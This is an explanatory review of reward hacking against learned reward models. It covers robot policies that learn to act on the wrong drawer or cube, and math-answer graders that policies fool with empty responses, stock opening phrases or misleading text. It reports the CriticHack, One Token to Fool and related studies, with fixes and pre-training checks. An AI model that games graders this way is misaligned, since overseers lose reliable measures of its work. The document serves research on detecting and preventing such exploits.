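Poor filtering can still make a policy worse. Wu and colleagues scored 60 real attempts per task and trained the policy to imitate the higher-scoring ones. On opening a drawer, scores from the unmodified Qwen3-VL lowered the success rate from 47% to 18%, while scores from their fine-tuned model raised it to 62%. On pulling a tissue from its box, the two sets of scores raised the success rate from 8% to 95% and 88%.

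### The same attempt under a different wording

A vision-language reward model takes the instruction as part of its input, so rewording the instruction can change the reward even when the meaning stays the same. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tests this by rewording the goal while keeping the robot's attempt fixed. The models often gave contradictory scores, and the problem persisted in models with greater general ability.

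When reward models were used to choose the best of several recorded attempts, those with more contradictions chose worse ones, even compared with models whose average error was similar. This can happen because models with the same average error can rank attempts differently. A model that grades every attempt one level too low has an average error of 1 but ranks them all correctly, while a model that grades some attempts one level too high and others one level too low has the same average error and can pick the wrong attempt.

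The wording usually stays the same during training, so the policy would never encounter the contradiction. It would optimize whichever version of the reward the engineer's phrasing produced.

### What current models can judge

Liang and colleagues tested 27 reward models and general-purpose models on 1,117 videos of real robots, covering 52 tasks. The videos show trained policies attempting the tasks, so the failures were natural. Annotators marked when each part of a task was completed or undone.

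Current models are fairly good at judging how an attempt ended. For the strongest models, the attempt with the highest final score was the most complete one at least three quarters of the time, compared with less than half for a random choice. Current models are much worse at detecting lost progress within an attempt. The table compares four models with a clock baseline, which uses elapsed time instead of the video. VLAC-Cut is a specialized model trained on attempts with setbacks and recoveries, and GPT-6.1 Sol is a general model from OpenAI. The first two columns are correlations, with a maximum of 1.

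| | Agreement with elapsed time in successes | Agreement with final completeness | Losses of progress detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | 1.00 | 0 | 0% |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.81 | 0.31 | 4% |
| Robometer 4B | 0.83 | 0.47 | 26% |
| VLAC-Cut 30B | 0.70 | 0.26 | 27% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, given the whole video | 0.90 | 0.70 | 24% |

The first column is a common measure of quality for progress models, and the clock does better on it than all of them. Time and progress advance together in a successful demonstration, so a good result on this measure doesn't show which of the two a model is tracking. In one failed attempt, a robot returning books knocked over the shelf after about 20 seconds. Five of nine models lowered their progress scores, but two ended with higher scores than before the shelf fell.

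General models detected many of the setbacks that followed a dropped object, but when the robot put an object in the wrong place, they were barely more likely to report a setback than at any other time. Unlike a drop, a wrong placement looks like progress unless the model compares the destination with the instruction. Training on relabeled videos doesn't teach this comparison particularly well, because relabeling changes the whole instruction, whereas a misplaced object changes one relation in the scene.

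None of the models could signal that the camera had missed the decisive moment, and many still gave scores that indicated progress when the view showed nothing relevant to the task. Xu and Denil's lifting policy exploited this kind of weakness when it dropped the object out of view. Extra cameras helped the models that accept each view as a separate input. Larger versions of a model scored about as well as smaller ones.

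Liang and colleagues therefore argue that how accurate a reward model must be depends on its use. A model used to choose among finished attempts or filter data only needs to rank them well, and the best models do. A model that gives a reward at every step must also lower it when the robot undoes its work or breaks a condition in the instruction, and no model they tested does this reliably. Training a policy directly on the model's score requires the most accuracy. In one such experiment, task successes increased, but so did failures involving the wrong object.

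## CriticHack: success and wrong-object failures rising together

The wrong-object experiment comes from *CriticHack*, in which Luo and colleagues (not the group behind *SERL*) trained robot policies against frozen vision-language reward models. Before trusting such a model, engineers usually check that it scores successes above failures and that the policy's success rate rises during training. Both checks passed in *CriticHack*, but the policy also learned to perform the instructed action on the wrong object.

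### The tasks and the independent measurement

In the first task, the instruction is "open the middle drawer", and the drawer above it is already partly open. An attempt succeeds if the middle drawer ends at least 54 mm open. A *wrong-object failure* is an attempt in which the robot performs the instructed action on another object and the requested task fails. In this task, the robot does so by pulling the upper drawer more than 20 mm further. In most of the remaining failures, the robot makes little progress of any kind.

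In the second task, the robot must stack a bright red cube on a wooden block. A decoy cube, either blue or nearly the same red, sits nearby. A wrong-object failure occurs when the robot stacks the decoy instead.

The robots use *diffusion policies*, which start from random noise and refine it in steps into a short sequence of arm movements. For the main drawer experiments, the team used PPO to fine-tune a policy trained only on demonstrations. Each training run used 5,040 attempts, with one reward at the end of each attempt.

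The reward was either Robometer's success probability at the last of eight video frames or RoboReward-8B's expected grade, rescaled to between 0 and 1. Both models were frozen. The simulator tracks the positions of the drawers and cubes directly, so its record of what happened doesn't depend on either model.

For comparison, the team trained policies on a true reward, the final opening of the middle drawer as a share of 54 mm. These runs used the same starting policy, algorithm and number of attempts, so only the reward differed systematically.

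### What training changed

On 512 test attempts, the starting policy opened the right drawer 17.2% of the time and the wrong one 14.1% of the time. The table shows how training changed these rates, in percentage points.

| Source of the reward | Success | Wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's published training recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
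| True reward | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Under Robometer, the success rate rose from about 17% to 27%, so someone watching only that number would have had no reason to stop training. Over the same period, the share of attempts that ended with the wrong drawer open rose to one in four. The team eventually trained eight policies on Robometer and eight on the true reward, and every Robometer policy gained more wrong-drawer failures than any policy trained on the true reward. The two groups had moved about equally far from the starting policy, as measured by KL divergence, and the finding holds for other definitions of how far the upper drawer must open to count as open.

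The published recipe subtracts one point per step, adds Robometer's progress estimate, and counts the attempt as finished once the success probability exceeds 0.6. In a separate set of drawer attempts, this test accepted 89% of wrong-drawer failures but only 73% of successes, and it accepted the failures about 60 steps earlier on average. Since every step lowers the total reward, the robot usually got more reward for opening the wrong drawer than for opening the right one.

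CriticHack traced the source of the new failures in a second starting policy, which had some earlier training on learned rewards, by comparing the same test attempts before and after five Robometer runs. Of the attempts that had previously made little progress, 302 became successes and 189 became wrong-drawer failures. Changes between success and wrong-drawer failure were much rarer, with 45 in one direction and 50 in the other. Training mainly replaced useless attempts with ones that looked better, some of which used the wrong drawer.

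The team then ran several of the simulator-trained policies on a real Franka arm in front of a full-size copy of the simulated cabinet. Each row of the table covers 120 trials, and the rows for trained policies cover three policies each.

| Policy | Success | Wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on the true reward | 20.0% | 10.0% |

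The 14.2-point gap in wrong-drawer failures has a 95% interval of about 4 to 25 points, so its size is uncertain, but it is unlikely to be due to chance. The Robometer policies' 6.7-point gain in success on the real arm is less certain because its interval includes zero. The evidence that both outcomes rise together therefore comes mainly from the simulator.

### Why the accuracy check passed

On the starting policy's attempts, Robometer's AUROC was 0.850, which suggests a reasonably good classifier. But its AUROC for distinguishing successes from wrong-drawer failures was 0.539, barely better than guessing.

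Both numbers can be true because AUROC is an average over pairs. Let *S* be the successes, *W* the wrong-drawer failures and *N* the other failures. Each pair of a success and a failure involves a failure from either *W* or *N*, so the overall AUROC is

A(S, all failures) = λ × A(S, W) + (1 − λ) × A(S, N),

where λ is the share of failures that belong to *W*. The starting policy had 72 wrong-drawer failures and 352 others, so λ = 72/424, or about 0.17. Robometer separated successes from the other failures well, with an AUROC of 0.914. The overall figure is therefore

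0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 = 0.850.

The easy failures have 83% of the weight in the overall AUROC. If Robometer had ranked every wrong-drawer failure above every success, the first term would be zero and the overall AUROC would still be about 0.76. Something close to this happened with the second starting policy. Across all the attempts the team collected from that policy and its trained versions, wrong-drawer failures scored higher than successes 63% of the time, and the overall AUROC was 0.813.

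Robometer seems to recognize the kind of task without identifying which drawer the instruction names. CriticHack tested this by changing the instruction while keeping the recorded images. With "pick up the cup", the scores of both successes and wrong-drawer failures fell below 0.02. With "open the top drawer", the scores of attempts that had opened the middle drawer rose from 0.68 to 0.75, and those of wrong-drawer attempts stayed near 0.6. Scores should have fallen for attempts that opened the middle drawer and risen for those that opened the top one. RoboReward-8B also scored the middle drawer higher when the instruction named the top one.

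This is a little surprising, because Robometer's training includes pairs of attempts at different tasks, meant to teach it to follow the instruction. But the pairs come from across a very large dataset, so the two videos will usually differ in many ways besides the object. In most pairs, a model can tell the videos apart without learning to distinguish one drawer from the one next to it.

The *Robometer* paper had already found this fault in a competing model, RoboReward. When a real robot trained on RoboReward's scores, RoboReward often gave the top reward for picking up the wrong object, and the policy reached 55% success, compared with 85% under Robometer. Robometer also did fairly well on the real-robot videos that Liang and colleagues collected. Few of the failures that lacked the required effect or broke a condition in the instruction got a final score from Robometer as high as a typical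 completed attempt's. Robometer's good results on other scenes evidently didn't carry over to this cabinet.

### Which outcomes grow

A reward model isn't safe to optimize just because it scores successes slightly above wrong-drawer failures. This follows from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, which reweights each initial attempt by exp(*wr*), where *r* is the attempt's score and *w* is the strength of optimization.

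Let p₀(*c*) be the share of initial attempts with outcome *c*. Adding up the attempts with that outcome gives its new share:

p(c) = p₀(c) × E[exp(wr) | c]/E[exp(wr)].

The upper average covers only attempts with outcome *c*, and the lower one covers all attempts. When *w* is small, exp(*wr*) is close to 1 + *wr*, and the formula becomes

p(c) ≈ p₀(c) × (1 + w × (E[r | c] − E[r])).

Under weak optimization, an outcome becomes more common if its mean score is above the mean of all attempts, even if it scores lower than success.

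The starting policy's successes scored 0.64 on average, its wrong-drawer failures 0.61, and all its attempts together 0.32, so the other failures must have averaged about 0.18. Successes and wrong-drawer failures are both far above the overall mean, so they should become more common and the other failures less common. If every attempt scored its group's average, *w* = 3 would raise successes from 17% to 36% and wrong-drawer failures from 14% to 27%.

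For a more careful calculation, the team used the actual scores and reweighted the starting policy's 512 attempts until the mean score had risen as much as it did in training. This predicted increases of 9.7 points in success and 7.2 points in wrong-drawer failures, while the eight Robometer runs averaged increases of 10.0 and 10.2. The match is good for such a simple model, though not exact. Reweighting can only change how often existing behaviors occur, whereas fine-tuning can also create new ones. The PPO runs also limited the size of each update, which is not quite the same as penalizing the total distance from the starting policy.

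*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives the same rule for chatbots that agree with a user's false belief. Weak optimization makes such agreement more common if agreeing answers score higher on average than correcting ones. Strong optimization can reverse this prediction, because the exact formula compares averages of exp(*wr*), which give extra weight to the highest scores.

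Suppose that one kind of failure scores 1 a tenth of the time and 0 otherwise, while every other attempt scores 0.3. The failure averages only 0.1, so weak optimization makes it rarer. But once *w* exceeds about 2.5, its occasional scores of 1 outweigh its low average, and it becomes more common than at the start.

### When success itself falls

Success rises in the drawer experiments because the policy still has many low-scoring failures to replace. Once those are gone, wrong-object failures start to replace successes if they score highest, and the true objective falls, as it did in Gao and colleagues' experiments with language models.

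Luo and colleagues produced it in a more restricted experiment. They froze the diffusion policy and trained only a selector that chose one of 24 fixed noise sequences to start from. In two runs trained with GRPO on Robometer's score, the outcomes of 64 test attempts changed as follows.

| | Successes | Wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| First run, before and after | 12 → 4 | 8 → 54 |
| Second run, before and after | 10 → 4 | 14 → 53 |

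Selectors trained on the true reward reached 54 and 58 successes, so the frozen policy could do the task. In this case, an engineer watching the success rate would notice a problem.

Stopping early would help in this restricted experiment, but it doesn't solve the problem in the main experiment. When training started from the policy with some earlier reward training, ten rounds with Robometer added 1.1 points of success and 0.7 points of wrong-drawer failures. After 40 rounds, the increases were 8.4 and 3.8 points. Both rose at every checkpoint in between, so less training meant fewer wrong-drawer failures but also less success.

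The restricted experiments also tested the formula more broadly, across 26 settings that covered both tasks, two reward models and two training algorithms. The rank correlation between predicted and measured changes was 0.89 for wrong-object failures and 0.79 for success. In the drawer settings with Robometer, the measured change in wrong-drawer failures had a correlation of 0.80 with the gap between those failures' mean score and the overall mean, but only 0.10 with the AUROC between successes and wrong-drawer failures. Even this more specific measure of accuracy predicted the effect of training poorly.

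### Predictions made before training

The stacking task is a harder test because comparing wrong-object failures with all attempts gives the wrong answer there. The starting policy chooses a cube mostly by position, not color, so if the two cubes swap places, it largely swaps which one it stacks. Stacking the decoy therefore takes the place of stacking the target, and the scores to compare are those of these two outcomes.

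Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made from the second of the two positions, whichever cube was there. With a near-red decoy, position affected the score more than using the correct cube did. The team used these scores to make three predictions before any fine-tuning.

With the target in the first position and the near-red decoy in the second, decoy stacks averaged 0.67 and target stacks 0.55. As predicted, decoy stacks increased, from 20% of attempts to 69%. Training on the true reward eliminated them.

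With the cubes swapped, target stacks scored an average of 0.73 and decoy stacks 0.52, so the prediction was that decoy stacks would not increase. Training reduced decoy stacks from 18% to zero and raised success to 88%. The mean score over all attempts was 0.34, so comparing decoy stacks with that mean would have wrongly predicted an increase.

The third placement returned the target to the first position and used a near-red decoy in some attempts and a blue one in the rest. Robometer gave blue decoy stacks in the second position an average score of only 0.17, so reaching for that position earned little reward in about half the attempts. Because the policy chooses much the same position whichever decoy is present, the team predicted that decoy stacks of both colors would decline. Training eliminated both and raised success to 84%.

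The near-red attempts in the first and third placements used the same arrangement of cubes. Training on these attempts alone more than tripled the decoy stacks, and adding the blue decoy eliminated the stacks. This is strong evidence that the outcome depends on which behaviors compete, not only on how the reward model scores a particular failure. It also suggests that the policy in the successful runs may have learned which position to reach for without learning to recognize the red cube. If so, moving the target after training could bring the decoy stacks back.

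### A check before training

The rule uses only the starting policy's attempts, so Luo and colleagues turned it into a check with four steps:

1. Run the starting policy once on the test scenes.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every attempt with the reward model under consideration.
4. Reject the reward model if wrong-object failures have a higher mean score than the attempts they compete with.

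On the drawer task, the last step compares them with all attempts, and on the stacking task, it compares them with target stacks. The check used 120 to 512 attempts, while one training run used 5,040. In a simulator, the labels require no human work. On a real robot, a person can supply them by watching videos of a single test pass, which is far less work than labeling every attempt during training.

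The table shows the results of the check in all nine studies. The last column is the change in wrong-object failures under the learned reward minus the change under the true reward, in percentage points. Two rows use a repaired version of Robometer's score, in which the program redraws the images before scoring them.

| Task and reward | Mean score of wrong-object failures | Mean score of competing attempts | Predicted increase | Difference from true reward |
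|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, Robometer | 0.61 | 0.32 | Yes | +9.2 |
| Drawer, RoboReward-8B | 0.95 | 0.79 | Yes | +9.7 |
| Drawer, Robometer's recipe | 0.70 | 0.63 | Yes | +9.2 |
| Drawer, second starting policy, Robometer | 0.70 | 0.34 | Yes | +5.3 |
| Drawer, redrawn images | 0.19 | 0.27 | No | 0.0 |
| Stacking, target first | 0.67 | 0.55 | Yes | +68.8 |
| Stacking, target second | 0.52 | 0.73 | No | 0.0 |
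| Stacking, target first, mixed decoys | 0.45 | 0.67 | No | 0.0 |
| Stacking, target first, redrawn images | 0.01 | 0.55 | No | 0.0 |

All nine predictions were correct. The team made seven of them before training, but worked out the two for the drawer policies trained directly on Robometer's score only afterwards. The studies overlap, with only two tasks and three starting policies among them, so they are weaker evidence than nine separate tests would be. The stacking predictions are the most convincing, because the rule's predictions differed even though the robot, starting policy and reward model were the same.

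The check predicts whether wrong-object failures will rise or fall, but the size of the gap doesn't predict by how much. Robometer's recipe had a gap of only 0.07 on the drawer task and did as much harm as Robometer's plain score, which had a gap of 0.29. This is partly because the two rewards' scores span different ranges.

The check was also correct on real images. In the starting policy's 120 trials on the Franka arm, Robometer's scores averaged 0.59 for wrong-drawer failures, 0.34 for successes and 0.10 overall.

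### Putting the other objects back

If a reward model fails the check, the obvious repair is to remove the policy's reward for moving the wrong object. The team did this by changing the images Robometer receives. After each attempt, the program restores the simulator's saved state for each of the eight frames, puts every object that the instruction doesn't name back where it started, and renders the frame again. Robometer then scores the new frames with the same instruction. In the new frames of a wrong-drawer attempt, the arm still pulls, but the upper drawer doesn't move.

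On the drawer task, this lowered the mean score of wrong-drawer failures from 0.61 to 0.19 and barely changed that of successes (0.64 to 0.61). Training three policies on the redrawn images raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.9 points, almost the same as with the true reward. On the stacking placement where Robometer had done the most harm, success rose from 19% to 82% and no decoy stacks remained. On the real arm, the repaired drawer policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for the original Robometer policies, and succeeded about as often.

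The team also tried several alternatives, which show why the details matter.

- **Rendering the images again without moving anything back.** In stacking, the three policies ended with 47, 88 and 91 decoy stacks in 128 attempts, up from 26. Putting the objects back is therefore what makes the repair work.
- **Giving no reward if another object moves more than 1 mm.** On the drawer task, 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes also nudged another drawer that far. Training on this rule cut successes from 88 to 25 in 512 attempts.
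- **Subtracting the score for an instruction that names the wrong drawer.** This should cancel any reward for opening that drawer, but Robometer barely reacts to which drawer the instruction names. The difference ranked wrong-drawer failures above successes about 81% of the time.

A small success classifier did work as a reward. The team trained it on 384 labeled drawer attempts, most of them from policies in earlier stages of the project, so its training data contained failures that policies had actually produced. Training the second policy further with this classifier as the only reward raised its success rate by 15.8 points and added no wrong-drawer failures. Multiplying the classifier's output by Robometer's score gave about the same result, so the much larger general model added nothing measurable. But the classifier needs labels for each new task, which general reward models are supposed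 to make unnecessary.

Redrawing the images requires no outcome labels, but it requires a simulator and a list of the objects named in the instruction. It also assumes that the robot never has to move any other object. If the instruction is to take a cup from a closed cupboard, putting the cupboard door back would produce images of an arm reaching through the closed door. The method also erases all movement of other objects, so it can't penalize a robot for knocking them over on the way to a success. This caused no extra trouble on the drawer task, since the repaired policies opened the upper drawer about as often as those trained on the true reward.

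The repair doesn't correct Robometer's misreading of the instruction. For that, Luo and colleagues recommend training reward models on hard negatives that show the same action applied to another object in the scene. *Robo-Dopamine 2.0* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) creates such examples by editing videos of successful attempts so that the robot handles the wrong object or the target becomes something else, and trains its model to give these versions negative progress. Policies trained with this model completed 71 of 80 insertions on a real robot, but a success rate can't show whether wrong-object failures also fell.

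Reward models may learn things from real failures that they don't learn from edited ones. In *Position: Good Embodied Reward Models Need Bad Behavior Data*, Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) added videos of failed attempts, with a reward label for each moment, to a general model's prompt. These examples improved its accuracy by about 10% even on the hardest tasks, which were using tools and pouring liquids. With them, the model sharply lowered its score when a robot dropped a wiper during an attempt that had looked fine until then.

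### What the check can miss

The check compares the average scores of labeled groups, so someone must name the failure beforehand. If nobody had labeled the upper-drawer attempts separately, they would have counted as ordinary failures. All failures together would have averaged about 0.25, below the overall mean of 0.32, and the reward model would have passed.

Watching the highest-scoring attempts is a simple way to find failures that nobody has named. Of all the attempts collected from the second drawer policy and its trained versions, 13 of the 16 with the highest Robometer scores were wrong-drawer failures. A person who watched only those 16 would have found the problem, although many of the videos came from policies that had already trained on the reward.

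Choosing the right comparison also requires some knowledge of the policy. On the stacking task, the team knew that the two cubes competed because they had studied how the starting policy chose between them. A user who compared decoy stacks with all attempts would have rejected Robometer in the two placements where it worked well. That mistake would have been fairly harmless, but in other tasks the wrong comparison could lead a user to accept a bad reward model.

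Finally, the check can only measure failures that the starting policy already produces. The two tasks suit it well because each has an obvious wrong object, which the starting policy chose in 14% to 20% of attempts. A failure that occurs in 0.1% of attempts has about a 60% chance of never appearing in a test of 512 attempts. Such a test could easily have missed the Berkeley arm's odd movement, which resembled none of the failures used to train its classifier.

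## Learned graders of mathematical answers

A mathematics problem often comes with a reference answer, so a grader only has to decide whether the policy's final answer means the same thing. Training a language model this way, with a reward of 1 for an accepted answer and 0 for a rejected one, is called *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*.

Comparing an answer with the reference is hard because 1/2, 0.5 and 50% can all be the same answer. A *rule-based grader* is a program that extracts the final answer, tidies its formatting and tests whether it matches the reference. It rejects correct answers in forms that its programmers didn't foresee. A *learned grader* is a language model that judges whether the two answers are equivalent. It accepts more forms, but it can also mistake wrong answers for correct ones. Both graders are classifiers, each with its own false positives and false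 negatives.

### DeepSeek's choice of rules

The Chinese company DeepSeek used rules to grade answers in one of the best-known training runs of this kind. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone. The model had to put its final answer to a mathematics problem in a set format, such as a box, so that a program could check it. For programming problems, the grader ran the model's code on test cases. During training, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

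DeepSeek's researchers avoided learned reward models for these tasks, whether they judged final answers or individual steps, because they had observed that policies exploit such models in large-scale training. Retraining the models would also have required a lot of computing power and complicated the process.

The team used preference reward models for general requests when it trained the later DeepSeek-R1, because rules can't grade requests that have no reference answer. It included these rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because it had found that longer training on them could lead the model to exploit them.

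### What rules reject

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, measured how often each kind of grader is wrong. They took 1,000 problems from each of four mathematics datasets, collected solutions from several language models, and had GPT-4o label each final answer as right or wrong. Two people checked 1,000 of GPT-4o's labels, including some for science problems, and almost always agreed with them.

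When a rule-based grader accepted an answer, it was correct about 99% of the time or more, but the graders rejected many correct answers. The table shows what share of a strong reasoning model's correct answers each grader accepted.

| Rule-based grader | Average of four mathematics datasets | Hardest mathematics dataset | General science |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERL | 86% | 78% | 35% |
| Qwen-Math | 92% | 86% | 58% |
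| Hugging Face Math-Verify | 93% | 88% | 47% |

In one case, a rule-based grader rejected 45° when the reference answer was π/4, which is the same angle. These errors were more common with stronger models, which solve harder problems with more complicated answers. A rule-based grader may therefore reject more correct answers as the policy improves.

Many rejections of correct answers have trivial causes. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four grader configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of equivalent answers. For one configuration, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures. The audit also found that one grader wrongly accepted answers that were off by one whenever the reference answer was 10,000 or more. A policy could gain little from this error, because its answers would already have to be almost right.

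### Better on fixed answers, worse in training

Huang and colleagues used learned graders to recover correct answers that rules reject. Their *hybrid* grader applies the rules first and passes only the rejected answers to the learned grader. For the learned grader, they tried a small general-purpose model with 1.5 billion parameters, then fine-tuned it on about 20,000 examples of correct grading. On rejected answers from the fixed datasets, fine-tuning raised the share of correct answers that the model accepted from 49% to 62%, and the share of accepted answers that were correct from 68% to 73%.

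They then trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with each grader. The table shows the best result from each run. The mathematics columns give average scores on six benchmarks, and the last column gives accuracy on graduate-level science questions. General-verifier is a publicly available model trained to compare answers.

| Grader | Mathematics, DeepscaleR data | Mathematics, Skywork-OR1 data | Science |
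|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 41.0 | 41.0 | 36.4 |
| Rules only | 55.0 | 58.7 | 41.4 |
| Rules and small model, before fine-tuning | 57.3 | not tested | not tested |
| Rules and small model, fine-tuned | 55.6 | 55.5 | 35.9 |
| Rules and general-verifier | 57.0 | 60.6 | 45.0 |

The fine-tuned grader was more accurate on fixed datasets of answers but worse as a reward. After about 450 steps on the DeepscaleR data, the training reward jumped, while GPT-4o's grades for the same policy fell steeply. The policy had learned to answer with a single symbol or long, meaningless text, and the grader accepted both. The same divergence appeared after about 400 steps on Skywork-OR1 and about 200 on science data. The fixed datasets were unlikely to reveal this weakness because they contained models' real attempts at the problems.

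The team also tested the graders directly with 13 kinds of fake answer. Fine-tuning had made the small model easier to fool with misleading introductory text, which succeeded 35.0% of the time, up from 21.7%. Before fine-tuning, the model already accepted meaningless symbols 23.6% of the time, but the policy trained against it never exploited this. Huang and colleagues suspect that the policy was too weak to find the error. If so, a training run without exploitation is poor evidence that a grader is safe for a stronger policy.

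A grader called xVerify was much more robust. It gives its verdict directly, whereas the graders that failed write out their reasoning first. In the main tests, no kind of fake answer fooled its 3-billion-parameter version more than 1.1% of the time, and during training its reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's. Huang and colleagues argue that misleading text can steer a grader's written reasoning, so a grader that writes none is harder to exploit. This is plausible, but xVerify also differed from the fine-tuned grader in size and training data.

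The gain from the successful hybrids is larger than the random-error formula suggests. On fixed DeepscaleR answers, adding the small model before fine-tuning raised the true positive rate from 93.5% to 96.8%. The reported precision implies that the false positive rate also rose, from about 0.5% to 1.6%. The difference between the two rates therefore grew only from 0.93 to 0.95, yet the trained policy scored 2.3 points higher. This is probably because the rules' errors are concentrated in certain problems, where the policy gets almost no reward for correct answers. Some of the gain may also be due to chance.

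### Answers with no content

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar failure in much larger graders, discovered after a training run collapsed. The grader in that run was Qwen2.5-72B, a general-purpose model that compared each answer with the reference. The policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and its KL divergence from the initial policy rose sharply. It had stopped solving problems and was writing only a short phrase of the kind that introduces a solution, which the grader accepted as a correct answer.

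Zhao and colleagues then gave a range of graders ten responses with no content, on problems from five datasets, so every acceptance was a false positive. Some responses were punctuation or blank space, and the others were stock opening phrases.

| Grader | Average accepted | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
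| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| General-verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |

These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the rates may not apply to current models. But ordinary accuracy tests did not reveal the problem at the time. Qwen2.5-72B graded 94.3% of answers correctly on VerifyBench, a benchmark for graders, and its agreement with human labels was close to the best in the study.

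The incentive to exploit such a grader is strong. Suppose a policy solves half of its problems and the grader grades every genuine attempt correctly. A genuine attempt then earns 0.5 on average, while a response with no content earns about 0.67. The empty response is also much easier to learn, since the same few words work on most problems.

Larger graders weren't reliably safer. Within the Qwen2.5 family, models with 7 to 14 billion parameters had good accuracy and fairly low false positive rates, but the rates rose again at 32 and 72 billion. Having the grader reason first and taking a majority vote over five verdicts lowered the 72-billion model's average false positive rate from 66.8% to 50.9%, but raised the 7-billion model's from 12.6% to 40.4%.

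Removing the problem from the grader's prompt, leaving only the response and the reference answer, reduced false positives much more in mathematics than in general reasoning. On grade-school math problems, it cut Qwen2.5-72B's false positive rate from 87.6% to zero. This may be because a grader that sees the problem solves it and compares its own solution with the reference, ignoring the response. On general reasoning questions, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, and a grader often needs to see these questions to judge the answers.

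### Adding empty answers as negatives

To fix this, Zhao and colleagues trained a grader on hard negatives. They started with 160,000 graded answers from earlier work. For 20,000 of these problems, they had a language model write a new solution, kept only its first sentence and labeled it wrong. Such a sentence typically describes an approach without carrying out any of it. They made sure that none of the ten test responses appeared in this data, then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on all 180,000 examples.

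| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Average accepted | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Before training as a grader | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Trained on the 160,000 ordinary examples | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Trained with the 20,000 first sentences added | 0.1% | 2.9% |

Most of the reduction came from ordinary training as a grader. The added negatives removed most of what remained, even in the worst case. The repaired grader's accuracy hardly changed, falling from 95.0% to 94.5% on VerifyBench and rising from 82.5% to 84.4% on a harder version.

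Zhao and colleagues tested the repaired grader only on fixed responses, not as a reward. Gupta and Joshi describe another study that trained policies against a repaired grader. Before the repair, 5 of 10 runs on one mathematics dataset collapsed, mostly into empty outputs. Fine-tuning the grader on content-free responses found by a search prevented all eight collapses that had occurred across two datasets. But another search found new responses that the repaired graders accepted between 9% and 31% of the time. A policy that explored more widely than those in the study might find these remaining errors.

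### Missed answers and undeserved rewards

When a grader rejects a correct answer (a false negative), the policy can often still earn the reward by writing the answer differently. In one experiment by Egashira and colleagues, the grader rejected every correct answer that contained a common mathematical formatting mark. The models stopped using the mark and eventually performed about as well as those trained with an error-free grader, though their style remained narrower.

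Real false negatives can do more harm. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which 38.5% of 226,000 rejected answers were correct. Recovering such answers during training raised the policy's average score from 51.8 to 54.5.

False positives are more dangerous than false negatives because a policy can learn to exploit them, but rule-based graders produce few. Gupta and Joshi report that, on a standard set of mathematics problems, a rule-based grader rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A learned grader rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. DeepSeek's choice of rule-based grading therefore looks sound for mathematics, where the rules accept most correct answers. It is less attractive in science, where the rules rejected about half or more of the correct answers.

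### Training with known error rates

Several teams have deliberately corrupted rewards to test how much random error training can withstand. Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, reversed every reward on a random share of the problems. Gupta and Joshi report that with 40% of problems reversed, a Qwen model still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.9% under correct rewards. The model didn't learn at 50%, where the reward carries no information. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%.

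*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* reports similar tolerance in programming, in runs repeated with three to six random seeds. Reversing all rewards for up to 20% of the groups of solutions lowered performance by less than 1 point on average, and reversing 30% lowered it by about 2. The uncertainty is larger than those losses, since the 95% interval at 20% noise runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. At 40%, performance dropped substantially.

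Errors in individual rewards did more harm than errors that reversed every reward in a group. At an error rate of 10%, the best score was 0.864 with individual errors and 0.891 with whole-group errors, compared with 0.900 without errors. One reason may be that GRPO compares solutions within a group. If all eight solutions to a problem are correct, they receive the same reward and the policy learns nothing from them. The same is true if all eight rewards are reversed. But if only one is reversed, training pushes the policy away from a correct solution.

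Rad and colleagues' programming runs add to the evidence that random false positives do slightly more damage than random false negatives. Gupta and Joshi compare two runs in which the true positive rate exceeded the false positive rate by 0.3. The policy scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives, 14.6 when most were false positives, and 20.8 under correct rewards.

Wrong reference answers are a different kind of error, because the same mistake recurs whenever the problem does. Earlier work had found that training on answers that were supposedly all incorrect reduced performance by only about 5%. According to a blog post from the investment firm Bridgewater, many of those answers were correct. Training on truly wrong answers reduced performance by over 9%.

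The choice of model probably makes these results look better than they should. Gupta and Joshi found that 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model. In one of these studies, random rewards raised a Qwen mathematics model's score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Another team gave the same model the first 60% of each test problem, and the model could reconstruct the rest for more than half of them. It had probably seen the test during its original training, so some of the improvement may have come from recalling answers rather than from the reward.

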